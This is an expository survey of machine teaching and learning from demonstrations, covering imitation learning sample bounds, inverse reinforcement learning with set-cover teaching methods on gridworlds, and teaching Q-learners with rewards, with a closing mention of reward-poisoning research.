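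Foster and colleagues proved their version for a learner that maximises the probability it assigns to the expert's actions. Their proof also covers policies that act at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, they kept the total reward on a fixed scale and found that the learner's loss did not grow with episode length.

They also showed that, for a small class of fixed policies, asking the expert for advice can't improve on this rate in general. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) likewise describes the rate as the best possible even for interactive learners. Asking does help when each step has its own policy and mistakes are easy to correct. If one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most μ, then μ can replace R in the bound for DAgger, an algorithm that has the expert label the states the learner reaches. A billiards coach does something similar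 when she says what she would play from the positions the novice ends up in.

An expert who acts at random is harder to match. In the worst case, the loss shrinks only as 1/√n, and Foster and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. Rajaraman and colleagues had obtained a rate close to 1/n for random experts, but they bounded the average loss over all possible datasets. A learner that copies the expert's observed action frequencies sometimes earns more reward than the expert and sometimes less, and these differences cancel in the average.

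### Experts who slip

Asking the expert often helps in practice, even though in theory it rarely should. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain this by the expert's errors. In their model, the expert follows a good policy, but at each step, with probability η, it takes a random action instead. The learner has to do as well as the expert would without these random actions.

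If the learner has only recorded runs, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose a single slip takes the expert off the right route for good. At η = 0.05, only about one run in 170 gets through 100 steps without a slip, and only about one in 28,500 gets through 200. The data therefore contain very few examples of the late part of the route, and knowing exactly how the expert slips does not add any.

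A learner that can ask for advice doesn't have this problem. Once it knows the first part of the route, it can follow that part without slipping and ask what to do next. The expert's answers are still wrong 5% of the time, but the learner can average out the errors by repeating its questions. Sriraman and colleagues proved that, when the learner knows how the noise works, the number of rounds it needs grows no faster than H².

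They tested the idea on language models with *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model indicates what it would have written at each point. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% of the teacher's outputs corrupted. The other was solving school mathematics problems, with the teacher set to produce very random text. In both, their version of the method clearly outperformed behaviour cloning and the standard form of distillation. With a reliable teacher, the methods did about equally well.

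An expert can also be consistently mediocre, and the guarantee for imitating such an expert is weaker. *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) proves that if a learner predicts the expert's action wrongly with probability ε, its loss compared with the expert is at most of order √ε in general, but at most of order ε if the expert is close to optimal. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a loss of no more than about 0.01 therefore requires an error rate of at most 1% with a near-optimal expert, but at most 0.01% with an arbitrary one.

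### When many answers are right

A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording, and a learner needs to produce just one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, therefore make no assumption about how the expert chooses among correct answers. They assume only that the learner knows M candidate reward functions, one of which correctly specifies the right answers. For each question, the learner answers and then sees one correct answer, but is not told whether its own was correct.

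An obvious rule is to discard every candidate that contradicts a demonstration and give the answer that most of the remaining candidates accept. With M candidates, this rule can make M − 1 mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and every question has an answer X that only the true candidate rejects and an answer Y that only one false candidate rejects, a different one each time. On the first question, X and Y are each accepted by 999 candidates. If the rule breaks ties by picking X, it is wrong, and the demonstration of Y eliminates only one candidate. This can repeat on each new question, for 999 mistakes in total, until only the true candidate is left.

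Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving each candidate a weight, initially 1. The learner gives the answer with the most weight and discards candidates as before. It also doubles the weight of every remaining candidate under which its own answer is wrong, even though it doesn't know whether that answer was wrong. The learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so the discarded candidates weigh at least as much as those about to be doubled, and the total weight never rises above its starting value, M. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake and can't exceed that total, so the learner makes at most log₂ M mistakes, which means at most nine for 1,000 candidates. In the example with X and Y it makes only one, because the first doubling breaks the tie in favour of Y.

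For questions drawn at random, this leads to a sample complexity of order

(log M + log(1/δ))/ε

when the demonstrations are always correct. The learner succeeds without identifying the reward function, which may be impossible. If one candidate accepts only the answer 0 and another accepts both 0 and 1, no correct demonstration can prove that the first is true, since the second also accepts every answer that the first does. Always answering 0 is nevertheless safe. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations can fail here, because a policy that answers 0 on the questions it has seen and 1 on all others fits the data perfectly.

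If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the factor 1/ε can become 1/ε². Chakraborty and Ma (2026) proved in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that this is unavoidable for a learner that gives one answer, but that two answers are enough to restore 1/ε. Suppose one of two answers is always right, and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. To do about as well as the demonstrator, a learner with one answer must find out which of the two the demonstrator favours. Because 52% is so close to 48%, it takes about 940 demonstrations on average before the odds reach 20 to 1. A learner that can submit both answers needs no demonstrations, because one of the two is always right.

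With k answers, where k is at least 2, the number of demonstrations for any demonstrator is of order

(1/ε)(log M/log k + log(1/δ)).

Extra answers beyond the second therefore help only slightly. If the learner must match the demonstrator under all M reward functions at once, the factor 1/ε remains but the saving from log k can disappear. In both cases, Chakraborty and Ma count only the best of the k answers, which is useful only if someone can tell which answer is best, for example by running a program or checking a proof. They also compare this best answer with the demonstrator's single answer, so part of the improvement comes from an easier test.

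### Teaching bounds and learning bounds

Only some of these results measure teaching, while the others describe how much a learner gets from data that nobody designed for it. In the table, ε is the loss the learner may incur. The table omits constants, logarithms of 1/δ and other minor factors.

| Setting | Who selects what the learner sees | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm of a bandit | teacher | 1 |
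| Any policy over S states | teacher | S |
| Diamond game | teacher | 2 |
| Matching a teacher's performance | teacher's fixed policy, after the learner does badly | limited by the mistake bound |
| Copying runs, policy changes at each step | nobody | SH²/ε |
| Copying runs, \|Π\| fixed policies | nobody | R log \|Π\|/ε |
| Expert with random slips | learner, by asking | H² log \|Π\|/ε² |
| One answer, correct demonstrator | nobody | log M/ε |
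| One answer, any demonstrator | nobody | log M/ε² |
| k ≥ 2 answers, any demonstrator | nobody | log M/(ε log k) |

A lower bound for data that nobody selected doesn't apply to a teacher who can choose which states to show. In the worst case for copying an expert's runs, the learner fails because it has never seen the expert act in certain rare states, and such a teacher can show those states. With 100 states and 50 steps, showing the right action for every state at every step takes 5,000 actions, as many as 100 ordinary runs contain, and the learner then has no loss. With the expert's own runs, the bound above requires about 92,500 runs to guarantee an average loss of one point out of 50.

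## How well can demonstrations pin down a reward function?

A policy copied from an expert may not work outside the environment where the expert acted. If someone adds a wall to the taxi's grid, the turns that the learner has memorised may no longer reach the destination, whereas a learner that knows the reward function can plan a new route. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour.

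### What one action reveals

Research on teaching IRL learners usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state:

R(s) = w·φ(s).

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as whether it contains mud, and w lists their weights. The learner knows the features and how the environment works, but not the weights.

Let μ(s, a) be the total amount of each feature that the expert can expect to encounter after taking action a in state s and then following its usual policy, with later amounts discounted. The value of taking action a is then w·μ(s, a). If an optimal expert takes a when it could have taken b, then a must be worth at least as much, so

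w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. Each demonstrated action gives one such constraint for every alternative the expert did not choose.

The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. For linear rewards, it consists of the weights that satisfy the constraints from every state.

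### Two demonstrations on a six-cell grid

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) illustrates this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top-left cell is the exit, the top-middle cell is grey and the rest are white. The two features are the two colours, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the top-right corner, the optimal policy avoids the grey cell by going down, left, left and up.

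Suppose the first demonstration starts in the bottom-middle cell and goes left, then up to the exit. The expert could have taken a route of the same length through the grey cell, so grey can't be better than white. The expert also left as soon as possible, so white can't have a positive reward. The learner concludes that w_grey ≤ w_white ≤ 0, which still allows the two weights to be equal.

The second demonstration starts in the top-right corner and takes the detour, which is two steps longer than the direct route. This is optimal only if

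w_grey ≤ (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) w_white ≈ 2.54 w_white,

so a grey cell must cost at least 2.54 times as much as a white one.

With the white weight on the horizontal axis and the grey weight on the vertical axis, the first demonstration leaves a 45-degree wedge below and to the left of the origin, with one edge running straight down and the other along the diagonal. The second demonstration moves the diagonal edge closer to the vertical one, leaving a wedge of about 21.5 degrees. This wedge is the whole behavioural equivalence class of the optimal policy, so further demonstrations on this grid can't narrow it. The second demonstration alone would have been enough, because the detour passes through the bottom-middle cell.

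The wedge still contains infinitely many reward functions. White and grey weights of −1 and −3 lead to the same policy as −1 and −10, or as −2 and −6. If each reward function counted as a separate concept under the original teaching dimension, no number of demonstrations would be enough to teach one, because doubling all the weights never changes what an expert does. Brown and Niekum instead end the lesson when all the remaining reward functions lead to the teacher's policy.

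Weights of zero satisfy every constraint but make every policy optimal, so Brown and Niekum assume that the learner avoids constant rewards. Weights exactly on the edge of the wedge are also a problem, although Brown and Niekum's proposition doesn't exclude them. If the penalty for grey is exactly 2.539 times the penalty for white, the detour and the direct route are equally good, and the learner might take the direct one. To be sure of taking the detour, it has to choose weights strictly inside the wedge.

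### Teaching as covering constraints

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) chose demonstrations by how much they shrink the set of possible weights. Their teacher draws many random weight vectors and counts how many satisfy all the constraints so far. It then adds the demonstration that would eliminate the most of these remaining vectors, and repeats. For any given number of demonstrations, this greedy method eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best selection would, apart from sampling error.

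The best demonstrations start where the expert's top options are almost equally good. In one task with two equally valuable exits, the teacher used starting points on either side of the midpoint between them, much as a teacher of a threshold shows one example on each side of it. Demonstrations from random starting points followed the same optimal policy, but the learner needed about 16 times as many of them to perform similarly in two of the tasks and about 8 times as many in the other two.

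Brown and Niekum object that the weights in a small set may still lead to different policies. The method can also stop much too early. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the two constraints together form an equation. The remaining weights then lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the method measures no uncertainty even if those weights differ greatly.

Their own method, *Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (SCOT), works directly with the constraints that define the equivalence class:

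1. Compute the optimal policy and its expected feature counts.
2. Write down the halfspace constraints for every state.
3. Use linear programming to remove constraints that the others already imply.
4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining constraints each one teaches.
5. Repeatedly choose the demonstration that teaches the most constraints not yet covered, until none are left.

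Brown and Niekum give a guarantee of 1 − 1/e for this method as well, but it applies to how many constraints a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. When the method must cover every constraint, its lesson can be longer than the shortest one by a logarithmic factor, as with greedy lessons for ordinary concept classes. The guarantee also requires error-free demonstrations and a learner that enforces every constraint they imply, as several standard IRL algorithms do when they assume a perfect expert.

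In tests on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

| Method | Actions shown | States where the learner then acted wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT without removing redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 seconds |
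| Random optimal actions | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

SCOT's lesson is about as long as the random one but leads to far fewer mistakes. It is much shorter than a lesson that shows the right action in each of the 81 cells, which a learner that knows nothing about the features would need. Much of this reduction comes from removing redundant constraints. The volume method gives the shortest lessons only because it stops before the learner knows enough.

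SCOT needs to know the optimal policy, so a learner can't use it to choose its own questions. Brown and Niekum used it as a benchmark for learners that ask for demonstrations. On 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the states where it risked the largest losses came close to SCOT. A learner that asked about the states where it was most uncertain which action to take ended up no better than one that asked at random.

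They also designed a learner that assumes its demonstrations come from a teacher. For each candidate reward, it checks whether the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen. In a small example with orange, black and white states, one demonstration fits several policies. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns them equal probability, but the new learner favours the policy under which orange and black are equally good and both are better than white, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown something else. In a ball-sorting task, the new learner needed fewer demonstrations than the ordinary one. This is the same kind of inference that shortens lessons under the STD, so it too can go wrong if the demonstrator wasn't trying to teach.

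### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

A teacher can also say which of two trajectories is better, improve a trajectory that the learner produced, or stop the learner partway through. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat all of these as constraints of the same form on the reward weights. If the teacher prefers one trajectory to another, its weighted feature total must be at least as large as the other's. If the teacher makes an emergency stop, the learner infers that staying put was better than carrying on. The *generalised* behavioural equivalence class is the set of weights that satisfy every constraint from the feedback.

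The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it the teacher can give. Larian and colleagues first compared four kinds of feedback on a small grid with two features, using five randomly drawn queries of each. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration gives constraints for every state it passes through, while a comparison, correction or emergency stop gives only one constraint. The order was the same with any number of queries from one to 20, although comparisons came close to demonstrations from about 15. A demonstration and an emergency stop each counted as one query, though a person may find a full demonstration much harder than pressing a button.

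With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the possible rewards most, followed on this grid by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Every demonstration, correction or stop amounts to a comparison between particular trajectories, so a teacher who can compare any two trajectories can convey everything the other kinds of feedback can. To prove that comparisons are strictly better, Larian and colleagues assume that the other kind of feedback leaves the order of at least one pair of trajectories undetermined.

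Suppose the true weights in the six-cell grid are −1 for white and −10 for grey. The teacher could compare the direct route from the top-right corner with waiting there for five steps and then taking the detour. The second route is better, so the penalty for grey is at least 5.2 times the penalty for white. No demonstration could show this, because an optimal expert would never choose either route.

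### Why one environment may not be enough

The extra information doesn't change the policy on the original grid, where demonstrations already determine it, but it can matter on other grids. On a second grid, where the detour is four steps longer than the direct route instead of two, the detour is worthwhile only if the penalty for grey is at least 3.79 times the penalty for white. A learner that chose rewards of −1 for white and −3 for grey after seeing demonstrations on the first grid would go straight through the grey cell, whereas its teacher would go around it. The comparison above would have prevented this mistake.

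Larian and colleagues proved that sometimes no feedback from a single environment is enough to determine the reward function. If every trajectory in the first environment crosses only white and grey cells, no feedback there can reveal the weight of lava. A learner that gives lava a positive weight will fit all the feedback and then walk into lava in the next environment. The theorem covers any direction in the space of weights that affects comparisons in the second environment but not in the first. Changing the true weights along that direction gives a reward that fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts some from the second.

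The ambiguity is larger if the reward doesn't have to be a sum of a few known features. We can give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for −Φ(s₀) from the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour in a fixed environment can't remove this ambiguity, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces.

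Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards consistent with the data lead to the same result in the intended use. They therefore compare the rewards that would produce the same data with the rewards that are interchangeable in a given application. Demonstrations from the six-cell grid are enough for acting on that grid but not on the one with the longer detour.

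A second expert with the same reward function can help if she acts in a different environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who choose better actions more often, with probabilities from which we can calculate how much better one action is than another. For one such expert, any choice of long-run values for the S states gives a reward that explains her behaviour, so S numbers remain unknown. A second expert adds S more unknowns, but both experts' values must give the same reward for every state and action. With A actions, that gives SA equations in 2S unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when these equations have rank 2S − 1, which a computer can check.

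No number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what they do. A farmer may love or hate rain, but if she can't affect whether it rains, an extra reward for rainy days will never change her choices. This ambiguity may also be harmless, as long as the learner never gains any control over the weather.

### Choosing environments first

Larian and colleagues' method, *Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching* (HSCOT), extends SCOT to several environments. The teacher first lists all the constraints that the available feedback could produce in any of the training environments. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, until the chosen environments cover them all. Finally, it chooses individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same greedy way.

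The tests of HSCOT used six-by-six grids and a set of lava mazes. Each test had 50 layouts with the same reward function and kept ten of them out of the lesson. The measure was *regret*, the reward the learner lost in those ten layouts compared with the optimal policy, averaged over ten repetitions of the experiment.

| Test | HSCOT, regret in unseen layouts | Uniform teaching with the same number of queries |
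|---|---|---|
| Six-by-six grids | zero with every kind of feedback | substantially higher with every kind |
| Lava mazes | near zero | some regret with every kind |

Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback for HSCOT. In one map of all 50 lava mazes, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three kinds left none. With uniform teaching, however, stops did better than comparisons in the lava mazes, because stops tend to happen just before the learner enters lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch it.

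HSCOT also covered every available constraint, by design, whereas uniform teaching covered only a small fraction. But the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of environments contributed. With demonstrations, both methods spread their feedback over several grids, an average of 4.3 for HSCOT and 5.2 for uniform teaching. HSCOT chose both the environments and the feedback within them, so separating the effects of these choices would require a test that kept one of them random.

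### Learners that see the world differently

All these methods assume that the learner uses the teacher's features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives the example of a human driver teaching a car. The driver may think in terms of high-level concepts that the car's distance sensors and cameras don't capture.

In the simplest case, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to a common scale. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells, for a long-run average reward of 0.75 per step. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and moving back and forth between the first two cells, which averages −0.75. The learner therefore can't work out which of the two the teacher means, however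 many optimal demonstrations it sees.

The teacher can make the worst outcome less bad by demonstrating a worse policy. If the teacher moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner may again copy the mirror image, but its average reward is then −0.25 instead of −0.75. This helps only in the worst case, because if the learner were equally likely to go either way, both demonstrations would give it an average reward of zero.

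Haug and colleagues measure this problem by the *teaching risk*, the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner can't see, when the whole vector has length 1. In the row of five cells, the learner recognises only the middle cell, whose weight is zero, so the risk is 1. The risk would fall to 0.77 if the learner also recognised the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it recognised both end cells. If a learner perfectly matches the teacher's feature counts as far as it can see them, its true performance differs from the teacher's by at most the risk times the largest possible distance between two policies' feature counts.

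Demonstrations can't lower the teaching risk, so Haug and colleagues have the teacher also add features. This could mean giving a car another sensor or telling a person what to look out for. In their experiments, adding the feature that lowers the risk most worked much better than adding features at random. It worked nearly as well as simulating the learner with every possible new feature, which takes far more computing time and requires knowing the learner's algorithm. Learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic.

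A learner may also understand the demonstration but be unwilling or unable to follow it. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vegetarian who watches a robot demonstrate how to roast a chicken. In the paper's experiments, a star is worth 1.0, a plus sign 0.9 and a dot 0.2, and some learners avoid certain objects near the stars. An optimal teacher always goes to a star. A learner that won't go there tries to match the demonstration as closely as it can and ends up with almost nothing, although a plus sign would have been nearly as good.

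A teacher who knew about this aversion and adapted the demonstrations raised that learner's average reward from 0.01 to 7.20. The learner with the most aversions also avoided the area around the plus signs, so its reward rose only from 0.00 to 1.30. A learner with no aversions earned about 8 with either teacher. Repeating the optimal demonstration would not have helped the learners with aversions, because they already knew what the teacher did.

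A teacher that doesn't know the learner's preferences generally can't do better than ignore them unless it gets feedback. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore let the teacher watch what the learner does after each lesson and adjust the next one. With either of their two methods, the teacher did nearly as well as one that knew the preferences from the start.

### Conveying human intent

Larian and colleagues want AI agents to keep acting on a person's intent when the agents' surroundings change. Their results support teaching in several well-chosen environments rather than collecting more feedback in one, and using demonstrations when the person can give only a little feedback. Haug and colleagues' work suggests that the teacher should also find out which features the agent can perceive before relying on demonstrations.

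These conclusions assume that the expert makes no mistakes. If the expert on the six-cell grid takes the direct route once by mistake, a learner that enforces every constraint will permanently discard the true weights, just as a wrong label eliminates the true concept. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the features inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

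A common remedy is to assume that the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best one. With weights of −1 and −10, the detour is worth 6.7 more than the direct route. The expert is then about 825 times as likely to start on the detour as on the direct route at β = 1, but only about twice as likely at β = 0.1. Starting on the direct route is therefore strong evidence about the weights at β = 1 and weak evidence at β = 0.1, so the learner needs a good estimate of β. Poor demonstrations can even be useful if the learner knows they are poor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding suboptimal demonstrations reduced the number of rewards that remained possible.

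Linearity is a weaker assumption than it seems, because a feature can be any function of the state. But someone has to supply the features, and for human intent that may be most of the work. Rolland and colleagues also mention a more basic limit, that some tasks can't be expressed as maximising a reward. IRL assumes that the expert's task isn't one of them.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used the same constraints to choose demonstrations that taught people how two simulated robots behave. In earlier studies of this kind, people's understanding of complicated policies seemed to stop improving at some point, even with several kinds of help. Narayan's participants also had to correct the robots' mistakes and explain their own reasoning, and the results suggest that this combination helped them remember the policies for longer. Participants who worked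 out what the robot was trying to achieve, roughly as an IRL algorithm does, were best at predicting its actions.

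## How far can a teacher get with rewards alone?

A dog trainer can't show a dog how to fetch a ball with its mouth, but she can give it a treat when it does something right. The user of a virtual assistant may find it easier to rate what the assistant did than to demonstrate what it should have done. Zhang and colleagues worked out how many steps a teacher who uses only rewards needs if the learner uses *Q-learning*, a standard method of learning from rewards.

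### Q-learning

A Q-learner keeps a table, the *Q-table*, with one number for each pair of a state and an action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates only that entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

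The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the entry, and γ is the discount factor.

With probability 1 − ε, the learner takes the action with the highest entry for its current state. Otherwise, it picks one of the other actions at random. This is called *ε-greedy* exploration. In this section, ε is the exploration rate, though earlier it stood for accuracy.

A teacher who can see the table can calculate what reward to give. Suppose the learner has just taken the target action, whose entry is 1, and the highest entry in that state is 5. The highest entry in the next state is 2, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. A reward of 9.2 raises the target's entry to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (9.2 + 1.8) = 6, making it the highest in that state. If α were 0.1, the same change would take a reward of 49.2.

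Zhang and colleagues assume that the teacher can always find a reward that moves the latest action to the top or bottom of the ranking, or leaves it where it is. A slow learner then takes no longer to teach than a fast one, because the teacher can use larger rewards. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues proved that α and γ do not affect the length of the best lesson if the tables start with the same ranking of actions.

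The teacher wants the learner to adopt a target policy, which need not be the best one for the environment. The lesson ends once the target action has the highest entry in the learner's table for every state, even if the entries are far from the true values. The learner then stops learning and keeps the policy. The teaching dimension is the smallest expected number of steps a teacher needs for the worst combination of target policy, starting table and MDP.

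### When the teacher can choose the states

A teacher who controls everything needs S steps when there are S states. She puts the learner in each state once, replaces its action with the target action and gives a large enough reward.

If the learner picks its own actions, the teacher may need it to visit each state several times. In the worst case, the target action starts at the bottom of the learner's ranking. A learner that never explores takes its top-ranked action, the teacher punishes that action enough to drop it to the bottom, and the next action moves to the top. With A actions, the target reaches the top after A − 1 visits.

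The teaching dimension remains S(A − 1) for every exploration rate ε. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the learner tries the target action on the first visit with probability 1/30, and one large reward then completes the teaching for that state. Otherwise, two actions remain above the target, and removing them takes 2.07 visits on average because the learner sometimes repeats an action that the teacher has already punished. The expected total is 1 + (29/30) × 2.07 = 3 visits, since the visits saved when the learner tries the target early exactly offset those wasted on repeated actions.

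### When the learner has to get there

Most teachers can't place the learner in any state they like. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider episodes of H steps, after which the learner returns to a starting state. D is the number of moves on the shortest path to the hardest state to reach. Suppose first that the teacher can still choose the next state, but only from those that have a nonzero probability after the learner's action.

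The "peacock" MDP shows how long a lesson can then take. Its neck is a row of D states, and its tail is a fan of S − D − 1 states at the end of the neck. In each neck state, one action leads onward and all the others lead to a trap, where the learner stays until the episode ends. Every action in the tail also leads to the trap, so an episode can include at most one visit to a tail state. If the target action is initially ranked last in each tail state, the learner has to visit each one A − 1 times.

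Even if the learner already prefers the right action all along the neck, it takes that action D times in a row with probability only (1 − ε)^D. Each attempt uses up a whole episode, so the lesson takes at least

(S − D − 1)(A − 1)H (1/(1 − ε))^D

steps on average. A learner without a teacher has to explore to find out what works, but this learner's exploration only makes it miss the states where the teacher wants it. At ε = 0.1, exploration makes the trips 1.7 times as long for a neck of 5 states, and 194 times as long for a neck of 50.

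Zhang and colleagues' teaching algorithm, *NavTeach*, comes close to this bound in any MDP by first teaching the learner how to get to a state and then what to do there. Suppose a house has four rooms. In the hall, left leads to the kitchen and right leads to the study, where right leads to the attic. The target policy is to go left everywhere. The teacher first makes the learner prefer "right" in the hall and the study, so that it reaches the attic, and teaches it to go left there. She then teaches "left" in the study. If she had done this earlier, she would have had to undo it to get the learner to the attic. Finally, she teaches "left" in the hall, which brings the learner to the kitchen, where she teaches "left" again.

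In general, NavTeach draws a tree of shortest paths from the start and finishes everything beyond a state before the state itself. If the learner wanders off the path, the teacher gives rewards that leave the table unchanged. She has to teach at most S − 1 moves for navigation and S target actions, so the lesson takes at most

(2S − 1)(A − 1)H (1/(1 − ε))^D

steps on average, which is of order SAH(1/(1 − ε))^D.

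If the environment picks the next state at random, the teacher controls only the rewards. Let p_min be the smallest nonzero transition probability. In the worst case, each move along the path succeeds with probability p_min(1 − ε), so p_min(1 − ε) replaces 1 − ε in the bound. A similar example with a branching tail shows that the exponential growth is unavoidable even for a learner that never explores.

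Suppose S = 10, A = 4, H = 20, D = 5, ε = 0.1 and p_min = 0.5.

| What the teacher controls | Teaching dimension | Steps in this case |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions and rewards | S | 10 |
| States and rewards | S(A − 1) | 30 |
| Rewards and the choice among possible next states | order SAH(1/(1 − ε))^D | about 1,400 |
| Rewards only | order SAH(1/(p_min(1 − ε)))^D | about 43,000 |

The last two figures leave out constants. With the constants included, NavTeach needs at most about 1,930 steps if the teacher can choose among possible next states, while the peacock needs at least 406. If the teacher controls only the rewards, the upper limit rises to about 61,800 steps, and attempts to reach the farthest state succeed once in 54 episodes.

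A short path with predictable moves is much easier. Chuang and colleagues describe a dog on a row of four tiles, with its home to the right of the last tile. The dog always starts next to its home, and the teacher wants it to go right from every tile. If the teacher only rewarded it for going home, the dog might never visit the other tiles. The best strategy is to encourage the dog to walk all the way left, and then teach it to go right on each tile. In simulations with ε = 0.1, this took 11 steps on average. A teacher who could put the dog on any tile would need only four steps.

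### Learning alone, rewards and demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning without a teacher takes the most samples, teaching with rewards takes fewer, and teaching with demonstrations takes the fewest. For learning without a teacher, they use a variant of Q-learning that explores systematically. They put its sample complexity at order H³SA/Δ², where Δ is the allowed shortfall in reward per episode between the learned policy and the best one. A teacher who controls only the rewards needs on the order of HSA steps if no state is too hard to reach, even if the learner never explores and might never find the best policy by itself. In the case above, if the reward per step is at most 1 and Δ is 1, learning without a teacher takes on the order of 320,000 steps, compared with 43,000 for teaching with rewards.

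However, teaching can take more steps than learning alone, because the teacher has to convey the target action in every state, while a learner without a teacher only has to find a good policy. With S = 30, D = 18 and everything else unchanged, the teacher's worst case rises to about 4 billion steps, while the figure for learning alone is about 960,000. Even a learner that always chose the right action would reach the end of an 18-state neck only once in about 260,000 episodes, so mistakes there barely reduce its reward. A teacher could skip those states too if a nearly optimal policy were enough.

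The figure for demonstrations isn't directly comparable either, because it assumes runs that nobody selected for teaching. For demonstrations that have to follow the MDP, Zhang and colleagues use the bound for copying an expert's own runs, which is of order SH²/Δ. With the constant given earlier, the bound is about 1,480 runs, or 29,600 steps, for the ten-state case. A teacher who gives well-chosen rewards and can choose among possible next states needs at most 1,930 steps.

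The peacock allows a fairer comparison because the target policy and the control over the next state are the same for both methods. A demonstrator walks down the neck once for each of the four tail states and shows the right action there, which takes at most four episodes, or 80 steps. Teaching with rewards takes at least 406 steps, because the learner has to try the wrong actions and sometimes falls into the trap on the way. Demonstrations are therefore better by a factor of (A − 1)/(1 − ε)^D, or about 5, in this example. This advantage disappears when there are only two actions and no exploration, because punishing one action reveals the other. So demonstrations need fewer samples than rewards when the teacher designs both lessons, provided that she can perform the task and the learner copies her.

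### A hidden table and limited rewards

Few teachers can see a learner's Q-table, and research on *reward poisoning* shows how much this matters. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards to make a learner adopt a chosen policy, so the mathematics is nearly the same as for teaching with rewards. According to *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an attacker who adapts to the learner's internal state can force the target policy in polynomial time, while a simple attack that doesn't adapt takes exponential time. One possible reason is that, on the row of tiles, if the rewards favour going right from the beginning, the dog reaches the far tiles only by going the wrong way several times in a row.

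An attacker may still succeed without seeing the table if the learner is good at finding the best policy. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies attackers who know neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. It assumes only that the learner will probably find a nearly optimal policy within a certain number of steps. Such a learner looks for whichever policy the rewards favour, so the attacker mainly needs to make the rewards favour the target policy.

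The assumption of unlimited rewards also matters, and Zhang and colleagues left the bounded case to future work. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.1, and the learner is in a tail state of the peacock where the wrong action has an entry of 10 and the target action has 5. Because the trap has value 0, a reward of 0 lowers the wrong entry by only 10%. The teacher therefore needs seven punishments instead of one, and each requires another successful trip down the neck.

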